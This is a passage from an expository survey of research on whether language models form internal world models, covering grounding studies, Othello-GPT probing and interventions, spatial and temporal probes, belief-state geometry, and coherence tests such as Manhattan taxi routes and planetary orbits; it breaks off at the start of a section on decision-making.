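Colour may be an easy case, since people write about it so much. Xu and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,400 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025). People had rated qualities such as how pleasant each word is, how strongly they experience the thing it names through smell, and how much that thing involves the feet and legs.

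Models matched people most closely on qualities that have little to do with the senses or the body, less closely on sensory qualities, and least on motor ones. One would expect this order if models learn from what people bother to write down. Few writers explain how climbing a ladder involves the legs, for example, because everyone who has climbed one already knows.

Models also trained on images were closer to people on qualities related to vision. Commercial models with visual training often differ from text-only ones in other ways, such as size, so the comparison doesn't prove that images made the difference. But training on images would favour visual qualities over others, while a general improvement would not obviously do so.

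The ratings measure how closely a model's answers resemble human reports of experience. A model could match those reports by learning what people say about ladders and still be unable to climb one. Weak agreement is therefore better evidence that a model lacks an ability than strong agreement would be that it has one.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Other researchers compare language models with vision models rather than with people. One early study, described by Coelho Mollo and Millière, found that a linear mapping could connect the internal spaces of 12 language models with those of 14 models trained only on images, and that larger models matched better. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that photographs and sentences are different views of the same world, so models that learn enough from either will converge on the same statistical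 model of that world.

The main measure of similarity works on pairs of images and captions. The images go into a vision model and the captions into a language model. For each pair i, researchers find the k nearest neighbours in each model's space, A_i and B_i, and count how many appear in both:

overlap = average of |A_i ∩ B_i| / k

Suppose k is 5 and the item is a photograph of a zebra with its caption. The vision model's nearest neighbours are a horse, a donkey, a giraffe, a tiger and a striped shirt. The language model's are a horse, a donkey, a giraffe, a lion and an elephant. The lists share three of their five neighbours, so the score is 0.6. Neighbours picked at random from 1,000 pairs would score about 0.005. Huh and colleagues found that vision and language models become more alike as they get larger.

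They also suggest what the models might be converging on. In an idealised world made up of separate events, a model could learn vectors whose dot products equal the events' pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two events occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

If zebras appear in 10 percent of scenes and grass in 20 percent, they would appear together in 2 percent by chance. If they actually appear together in 8 percent, the PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. Models trained on photographs and models trained on text would learn the same value if both sources recorded scenes in the same proportions, but the proportions differ. Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs, which are common in the world but rare in text because nobody needs to say that a dog has four legs.

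Later work has weakened the evidence for convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is calculated with the nearest-neighbour measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the original result on technical grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) summarises the problem: larger models leave more room for chance correlations, which may explain part of the apparent trend.

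Researchers also dispute what convergence would mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data share some structure, but rejects the Platonic explanation. That explanation treats the underlying reality as a probability distribution over events in the world. Such a distribution is not a representation, so representations can't converge on it, although they might all come to describe it.

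### What shared structure can show about reference

*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a more basic objection, known in philosophy as the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active when there is a horse, and also when there is a donkey at dusk. The state might represent horses and be wrong about the donkey, or it might represent "horse or donkey at dusk" and be right in both cases. Measuring what the state correlates with cannot determine which description is correct, because both fit the correlations equally well.

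Matching structures can still narrow down what a word might refer to. Real colour space is lopsided, so the distances between many colours may fit only one assignment of colours to words. Piantadosi and Hill cite researchers who aligned the word representations of different languages well enough to translate between them, without being told which words corresponded.

But these researchers could compare the two sets of representations because they had both, whereas a text-only model has only the colour words. Shared structure therefore shows that text contains information about colour, and that a few examples might be enough to connect the words with what a camera detects, but it does not show that the connection already exists. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion, since some mapping between any two sets of things is easy to find. They think shared structure can help determine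 what a representation is about only when combined with the right causes and history.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for the connection inside models by tracing how information about a model's surroundings affects the words it predicts. They found that the link forms mainly in the middle layers, where attention heads gather information about the surroundings and use it to predict the matching word, even though the models weren't trained specifically to do this. The same thing happened in conversations that included images and in state-space models, another design for processing sequences. It did not happen in one-directional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time.

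This goes further than a comparison of distances because the team tested causes as well as correlations. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, though, it demonstrates a link between one representation and another. The model receives the surroundings only as part of its input, so whether the word connects to a real object depends on how that input was produced. The same mechanism could connect "cup" to a real cup if the input comes from a camera pointed at one, but if the input is a written description, the connection still depends on whoever wrote it.

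## Finding a model of the world inside a transformer

Researchers can use probes to check whether a transformer represents the state of the things its text describes. They can then change that representation and see whether the output changes to match. The founding experiments use the board game Othello, because a simple program can work out the true board after any list of moves.

### Reading one square and changing it

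Let h be the list of numbers that a network computes for the latest token at some layer. A linear probe multiplies h by a matrix W and turns the result into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wh)

Researchers keep the network fixed, train the probe W on inputs with known answers, and test it on inputs not used in training. For comparison, they also train a probe on an untrained network, because even random weights preserve some information about the input.

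In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the enclosed discs then change colour. Suppose the opponent has discs on D6 and E6, C6 and F6 are empty, and no other line makes C6 legal. The player cannot move to C6, because F6 is empty and the discs on D6 and E6 would not be enclosed.

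A probe for E6 needs three rows, one each for "mine" (belonging to the player about to move), "yours" and "empty". The representations in these experiments have 512 numbers, but this example uses two. If h is (0.5, 2) and the rows are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), the scores are 1, 4 and −2.5, so the probe gives "yours" a probability of 95 percent.

We can change E6 to "mine" by adding twice the "mine" row to h, which gives (4.5, 2). The scores become 9, 4 and −6.5, and the probe now gives "mine" a probability of 99 percent. The edit was designed to change the probe's answer, so this doesn't show that the network uses the representation. To test that, we look at the network's prediction for the next move. If E6 belonged to the player, a disc on C6 would enclose D6, so C6 would be legal. The network should therefore give C6 a high probability if it uses this representation, and a probability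 near zero if the representation is only a by-product.

### Othello from moves alone

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and nothing in the data stated that the squares form a grid. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games.

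The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, the team removed all games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree, from the training data. A model trained on the remaining games still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time on games it had never seen.

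The team then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. These are the lowest error rates at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network, so it might be working out the board from the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* also raises this possibility. The results from the untrained network are some evidence against this, because a probe that could work out the board by itself should have done much better there than a linear probe, and it didn't.

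Interventions gave stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted h by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the board they wanted. They had to repeat the edit over several layers, because later layers partly restored the original board from unedited information. They then compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. On 1,000 test positions, the edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On another 1,000, with boards that legal play can never produce and whose legal moves the model therefore can't have memorised, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

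### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to predict the colour of each disc. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, and accuracy rose from about 75 percent to as much as 99.6 percent. Black moves on odd turns and white usually on even ones, so a black disc alternates between "mine" and "yours". A linear probe applies the same matrix on every turn, so it cannot easily recover colour from a representation that switches in this way.

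With a linear probe, the edit is a simple addition, as in the E6 example. Nanda and colleagues used such edits to reduce the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when changing a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when erasing a disc. This largely answers the worry that the probe was computing the board state itself rather than reading it from the model, since a linear probe can compute very little.

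Even a linear probe gets some of its score for free, because the list of moves shows which squares are occupied and who first placed each disc. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures how well a program can do with such simple clues and calls this the floor. The useful figure is how much of the remaining gap the probe closes:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.99, compared with a floor of 0.81 without simulating any flips and a ceiling of 1. It recovered 92 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling, calculated from the unrounded scores. The linear probe for black and white scored 0.74, below its floor of 0.80, so it provided no evidence that the network represents flips.

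Later experiments extended the result to other models and rules. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar features of the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games at once. In one Othello variant, players remove enclosed discs instead of flipping them. Probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in this variant nearly as well as probes trained on the variant.

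Chawla and colleagues also kept the rules but scrambled which token stood for which square. The probes for the two versions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random probes aligned in the same way. The network had therefore learned the same arrangement both times, regardless of which token stood for which square.

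### A collection of local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, examined how the network works out the board that researchers can read from it. It found many separate rules, each tied to particular squares, rather than the one general rule for flipping discs that a programmer would write. For example, if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one unit in the second layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

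This is a reasonable guess, because a move at A4 often encloses discs in that row. But the move may have been legal along a different line, in which case the discs in the row keep their colours. Other units then have to correct the mistake. The rule also works only at that spot on the board, so the network needs other units for similar patterns elsewhere.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. Short decision trees closely matched 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer. When the team replaced well-described units with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but removing those units sharply reduced its accuracy. Switching off only the units for one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal, had a smaller effect. With squares near the centre excluded, the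 move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76 percent where a different pattern did. The network does use these rules, but it often has other ways to reach the same answer.

The model does not always need the complete board either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the right moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the right board. With few empty squares left, simpler clues may be enough. But editing the model's internal board late in the game still changed the moves correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit.

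Whether a collection of heuristics can be a world model depends on how the heuristics fit together. If each one mapped past moves directly to a next move, the network would have no model of the board. In Othello-GPT, many heuristics contribute to a shared description of the board, and others use that description to find legal moves. The edits work because of this shared description.

Using many rules at once may also suit the transformer architecture. A person can update the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this for a whole game, and Othello-GPT has eight. A commenter on the heuristics analysis argued that the network may already be close to the best solution its design allows.

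A collection of heuristics can amount to a model of the current state, but it is less likely to be a reliable one, because rules that work in common positions can fail together in rare ones. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1 percent by move 58. They also cite earlier evidence that the championship version can treat the same board differently after different openings.

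Othello-GPT also represents some of the changes that a full world model must predict. Nanda and colleagues could read from the network which discs the latest move had flipped. When they removed that information for one disc, the network's moves better fit a board where the disc had not flipped, with average errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move had broken. Neither experiment tests planning, which is not needed to predict random legal moves.

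A network trained to play well may learn to look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, found that Leela Chess Zero, a transformer, represents good future moves and relies on them in certain positions. Leela receives the board as input, so this isn't evidence that a transformer can work out the board from a list of moves.

### Places and dates in language models

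Ordinary language models learn from far messier text than game records. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of about 40,000 places around the world, then trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They also trained probes to predict the coordinates of places in the United States and New York City, and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

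A probe's R² is the share of the variation in location or date that it accounts for. In the 70-billion-weight model, R² for the locations of places was 0.91 across the world, 0.86 in the United States and 0.36 in New York City. For dates, it was 0.84 for historical figures, 0.89 for songs, films and books, and 0.75 for headlines. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. Larger models generally scored higher.

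A probe could produce such a map even if the model represented only which country each place is in. For example, the probe could learn the average position of places in France and add it whenever the "in France" feature is active. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place in that country, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. In the largest model, leaving out the country raised this share from 7 to 16 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but not at the right coordinates. Features for larger regions, such as continents, could explain some of that success.

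Place names also give clues to location. A name ending in "-ville" is more likely to belong to a place in France or the United States than in Japan. Garg found that letter sequences alone gave an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States, but the probes still recovered 63 to 77 percent of the remaining gap. For New York City, letter sequences alone gave 0.33, and the published scores ran from 0.22 to 0.36. Those scores are not evidence that the model has a map of the city, since borough names and street numbers could account for them.

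Garg's check also casts doubt on a different use of probes. Earlier researchers had used them to read users' age, gender, education and social status from Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 percent accuracy, but a simple classifier could do about as well from the words of the conversations. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal those attributes, so the probes' accuracy cannot show whether the model represents them.

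The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Muddles about Models*, accepts the results but objects to calling the map a world model at all, arguing that correlations with space and time are not a causal model. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves describe the map as a basic ingredient, not a complete model. They also found some evidence that the transformer uses its representation of time. Setting a single unit in the 7-billion-weight transformer to different values changed the decade the transformer predicted for a song, a film and a book. This shows that the unit affects an answer about dates, but not that the transformer can reason about what happens over time.

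The location of Paris is also fixed, while a useful model of a room has to change when somebody moves a chair. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing for such a model in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, using descriptions of where objects stood relative to one another. They could read the objects' positions with probes, and their interventions indicated that the models used this information.

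A model may encode a map nonlinearly. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, a 2025 study of models trained on local directions and routes, nonlinear probes were far more accurate than linear ones. For a model trained on shortest routes, the average error in position was 3.0 units with a nonlinear probe and 18.7 with a linear one. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a map. But when a nonlinear probe succeeds, it is unclear how much of the map the probe computed itself rather than read from the model.

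### When the state is uncertain

An Othello player can work out the exact board from the moves, but text often leaves several possibilities open. The best predictor must then keep track of how likely each one is. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers do this. A belief state here is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state of whatever produces the text.

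One of their examples is a machine that repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit. It has three hidden states: about to produce the 0, about to produce the 1, and about to produce the random digit. An observer who starts midway through the cycle gives each state a probability of 1/3. After each token x, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Here η lists the old probabilities, and T(x) gives the chance that each state produces x and moves to each next state.

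Suppose the first token is 1. It was either the fixed 1, with probability 1/3, or the random digit that happened to be 1, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each probability by their total, 1/2, gives a 2/3 chance that the random digit comes next and a 1/3 chance that the fixed 0 does. If the next token is also 1, it must be the random digit, so the observer knows that 0 comes next.

If the second token is 0 instead, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The probabilities of 0 and 1 were also equal at the start, but the two situations differ one step later. After "10", another 0 would have to be the fixed 0, so a 1 would certainly follow. A 0 as the first token could also be the random digit, so a 1 would follow it with probability 2/3. A good predictor must therefore distinguish the two situations even though they give the same next-token probabilities.

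Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of similar machines. For one machine with three hidden states, the possible beliefs about its current state form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64-number representation reproduced that fractal, including on data not used to fit the map. When the team shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so fitting a linear map was not enough by itself to produce the fractal.

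Another machine had 36 possible belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95), but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well (0.31). The network had therefore learned distinctions that mattered only for later tokens. The match with belief states appeared only when the team combined all the layers.

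These machines had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, and the researchers did not intervene to test whether the networks used the representations. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) looked at how one such network computes its beliefs. Attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, which produces a different fractal in the middle of the network. The correct fractal appears only at the end. Like Othello-GPT, the network combines many partial contributions instead of updating the state one token at a time.

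More realistic text gives weaker results. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on documents steered by eight hidden states arranged in a ring. A probe on the best layer predicted an ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The state it rated most likely was correct 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for the ideal observer. A probe on a control model also predicted the current state better than chance, but it did not reproduce the observer's beliefs. The trained model had learned a noisy version of the right probabilities, and the probe's errors were far larger than those of the probes on Othello-GPT.

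## Testing whether the internal model is coherent

Researchers may be able to read a map from a network even if parts of the map are wrong. A coherent world model treats a place the same way regardless of the route taken to it, and it distinguishes between different places. Researchers who know the true rules of a world can test a model for both properties using only its outputs.

### Different routes to the same place

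The tests describe the world as a finite-state machine. It has a fixed set of states and, for each state, a list of the possible moves and where they lead. In a street map, the states are junctions. This map has three:

| Junction | Possible moves |
|---|---|
| A | East to B |
| B | East to C |
| C | West to B, or north on a road that bends round to A |

Starting from A, the routes "east" and "east, east, west" both end at B, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The route "east, east, north" ends back at A. East is the only legal move from both A and B, but the two junctions differ one move later. From A, a driver can go "east, east" but not "east, west", and from B the reverse is true.

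The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalizes this. Histories that reach the same state allow the same continuations. If the machine has no duplicate states and two histories reach different states, some continuation is legal after one but not the other.

A model that confused A with B would still predict the right next turn from either, and its mistake would appear only later. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example based on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that keeps no record of the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. Near-perfect prediction of legal moves therefore doesn't guarantee a nearly correct model of the game, even though perfect prediction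 in every position would guarantee a correct one.

The team therefore devised two tests that look further ahead. The compression test takes two histories that end in the same state and scores the pair 1 if the model allows the same continuations after both, and 0 if it doesn't. In the main experiments, a move counts as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1 percent. If a model allowed only "east" after the route "east", but both "east" and "south" after "east, east, west", the pair would score 0.

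The distinction test takes histories that end in different states and looks at the continuations that separate them:

recall = |B ∩ D_m| / |B| and precision = |B_m ∩ D| / |B_m|

D contains every continuation that is legal from the first state but not the second, and B contains the continuations in D that are legal from both states until their last move. D_m and B_m are defined the same way, using the model's predictions of which continuations are legal. For junctions B and A on the map, the true separating continuations are "east, west" and "east, north". A model that had "east, west" and "east, south" would have a recall and precision of 0.5. The random Connect Four program allows every move everywhere, so its recall is 0.

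### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast". One training set used the shortest routes, another used routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks.

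| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal turn | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path on 97 percent of trips that were not in its training data. A linear probe could also identify the current junction from the model's internal representations in 91 percent of cases. But when two routes led to the same junction and had the same destination, the model usually allowed different continuations after each.

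For the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one. With a 1 percent chance of replacement at each turn, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. The training routes average about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of trips would have included a detour, and the model probably failed on most of those.

The team also drew the map implied by each model's directions, using real streets wherever possible and adding false ones only when necessary. Even the map for the model trained on random walks included streets that ran in impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that headed east, and others that passed over other streets. The researchers then added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random slips.

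The model trained on random walks did best by far. It had 1.5 billion weights and 4.7 billion training tokens, compared with 89 million weights and 120 million tokens for the shortest-route model. Size and data quantity cannot explain the whole difference, because the model trained on altered shortest routes also had 1.5 billion weights, and 1.7 billion training tokens, yet did no better than the small one. Near-shortest routes never show what happens after a wrong turn. The two Othello models showed the same pattern. The model trained on random games did well on both tests and handled detours, while the model trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as a detour occurred.

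The random-walk model scored 0.50 on compression even though it performed well on detours, which also shows how strict the compression test is. Assigning a 2 percent probability to a street that doesn't exist is enough to fail a pair, but it wouldn't affect a driver who always takes the most probable turn.

Changes to training can also improve coherence. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. On the random walks, the model scored 0.71 on compression. Every model in that comparison chose legal next turns 100 percent of the time, so the usual test could not have detected the improvement. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also improved compression on taxi routes by training the model to predict several tokens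 at once.

All these scores are averages over sampled histories, so they may miss a model's weakest points. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a harsher test for chess, in which an adversary chooses legal moves to try to force the model into an illegal one.

### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

A model can also be accurate on its training task without having learned anything that helps with a new one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, illustrate this with the history of astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

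F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The team trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, only to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers introduced the inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate from a few examples in one way rather than another. The probe fine-tunes many copies of the model, each on a small set of examples of a different property, and examines how they extrapolate. Despite its name, it does not read the model's internal representations.

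A simple case is a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1 and can step left, step right or stay. The researchers assign each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled histories. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so the model should predict the same label for both, whatever that label is. Over many random labellings, the probe measures

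- respecting state: how often two histories that end in the same state get the same prediction;
- distinguishing state: how often two histories that end in different states get different predictions.

Both scores are rescaled so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. A transformer that always made legal moves on the line scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, a pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than one fine-tuned the same way without pretraining (0.71 and 0.84).

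Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. The models tended to give similar predictions for different states that had the same legal next moves, like junctions A and B on the map above. When fine-tuned to output the whole Othello board, they often produced a wrong board that still had the same legal next moves as the true one.

Pretraining did help with the new task of saying which colour had more discs. The pretrained transformer was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the untrained one. The board information that earlier researchers had read from such networks seems to help with some new tasks, even if 100 arbitrary labels are not enough to reveal it.

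For the planets, the properties were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine an orbit in Newton's theory. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force itself, and used software to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. In five separate samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, and none was Newton's law. One was

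F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities led the same software to the correct law in all five samples.

The formula changed from one sample to the next, which suggests that the transformer was extrapolating from local patterns and had no general rule. The formulas themselves are weaker evidence and don't show that the network stores them as laws, since the software will find some formula for any set of bad predictions.

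### Replies to the orbit experiment

One objection is that a small transformer trained only on coordinates is weak evidence about frontier models, which have also learned from physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three leading models of mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for only ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so a model that had learned Newton's law could still have failed to recognise that it applied.

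Another reply is that the experiment's design made Newton's law unnecessarily hard to find. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the tokens. The orbit model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The token embeddings start out random, so the model has to learn from data which intervals are close together. The published model had learned this only roughly. A linear probe could predict the true coordinates from its embeddings with an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit blurred into four clouds. Newton's law depends on 1/r², so a network that cannot measure distance accurately has little chance of learning it.

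In a simpler test with points moving back and forth along a line, the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^−1.15 × V^1.33

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of intervals. According to this formula, doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues then gave the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. The model no longer needed the spatial map, but small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the positions during training taught the model to tolerate such errors, and it then predicted orbits better than any version that used tokens.

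It still learned Kepler's description. When it could use the last 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it could use only the last two, the results were reversed, and the R² for the force rose to 0.999. The equation of motion suggests why:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

Here r(t) is the planet's position and a(t) is its acceleration, the force divided by the mass. Two positions supply everything except the acceleration, so the network has to compute the acceleration from the force. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

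The original failure was therefore not an absolute limit of transformers. But the team chose a history of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. This version also predicted orbits less accurately than the version that fitted ellipses, so ordinary training, which rewards accurate prediction, would favour the latter. All the simulated planets orbited the same sun, whereas the masses varied in the original experiment. Finally, the evidence from linear probes shows that the network represents the force, but not that it would apply Newton's law to a new task.

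### The same output from different networks

Two networks that behave identically can differ in how easily they learn something new. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea in several disconnected copies, such as one way of counting apples and another of counting bricks. It is entangled if changing one thing also changes something unrelated, as when adjusting hair colour in an image generator also alters the trees in the background.

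Their main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. On a website called Picbreeder, people bred such networks by repeatedly choosing images they liked from a set of random variations. One of these networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, and it reproduced the skull almost perfectly.

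Each unit's response can also be displayed as an image, so the researchers could see how each network built up its picture. In the bred network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the images were patchy and became symmetrical only at the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network could widen the mouth or make the skull wink, while similar changes to the copy caused meaningless distortions. Changing many weights at once in random proportions also produced orderly variations in the bred network and disorder in the copy, which is some evidence against the possibility that the copy contained the same features in combinations of units.

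No test of the pictures could distinguish the two networks, so compression and distinction scores would miss this problem. The problem would matter when a network has to learn more. Correcting one copy of a fractured idea leaves the other copies unchanged, and changing an entangled idea causes the kind of interference that leads to forgetting. Some findings in language models fit this description, such as their storing a fact and its reverse separately. Kumar and colleagues also point out that GPT-3's arithmetic depended on the kind of objects it was adding up.

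The comparison favours the bred network in one way, because it grew gradually from simpler images while the trained copy was given only the finished skull to imitate. A large language model learns from trillions of varied tokens, which may force it to reuse ideas more. Kumar and colleagues offer the idea only as a hypothesis about large models, and say that outward signs of the problem may fade as models grow, even if the problem remains inside them. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute without examining the inside of the networks.

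### Consistency in frontier language models

Researchers can check whether a language model's answers agree with each other, even though nobody can list every possible state of everything it talks about. In the 2024 tests by Vafa and colleagues, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after each set.

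Some recent models do much better on a related test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, checked whether seven models obey the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

Suppose a model uses a source's track record to judge whether a report is true. It assigns a 60 percent chance that the source is careful, a 90 percent chance that the report is true if the source is careful, and a 50 percent chance that it is true if the source is not. To be consistent, the model should put the overall chance that the report is true at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74 percent. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

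On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were significantly less consistent. GLM's inconsistencies mostly varied with the wording of the question, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but Gemini's and Haiku's persisted across wordings. Longer reasoning did not help. The two most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

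Consistent answers can still be wrong, but in all seven models, larger inconsistencies tended to go with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). The test covered 90 items, each involving only a few records. It therefore shows only that the best models can reason consistently about a small situation described in their input, which requires much less than having a coherent model of a city.

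Predicting the effects of actions may be harder. *ScratchWorld* (2026) tested seven models on small programs written in Scratch, a visual programming language. The models received the current state and an action, but not the program. Most failed to identify which parts of the state would change. The strongest could identify them but got the new values wrong. Some of these errors may be due to missing information, because the models had to infer the program's rules.

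### When a good model goes unused

An agent can give a wrong answer even when its internal model is right. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that we can't always tell from a bad decision alone whether the agent's forecast or its way of choosing was at fault.

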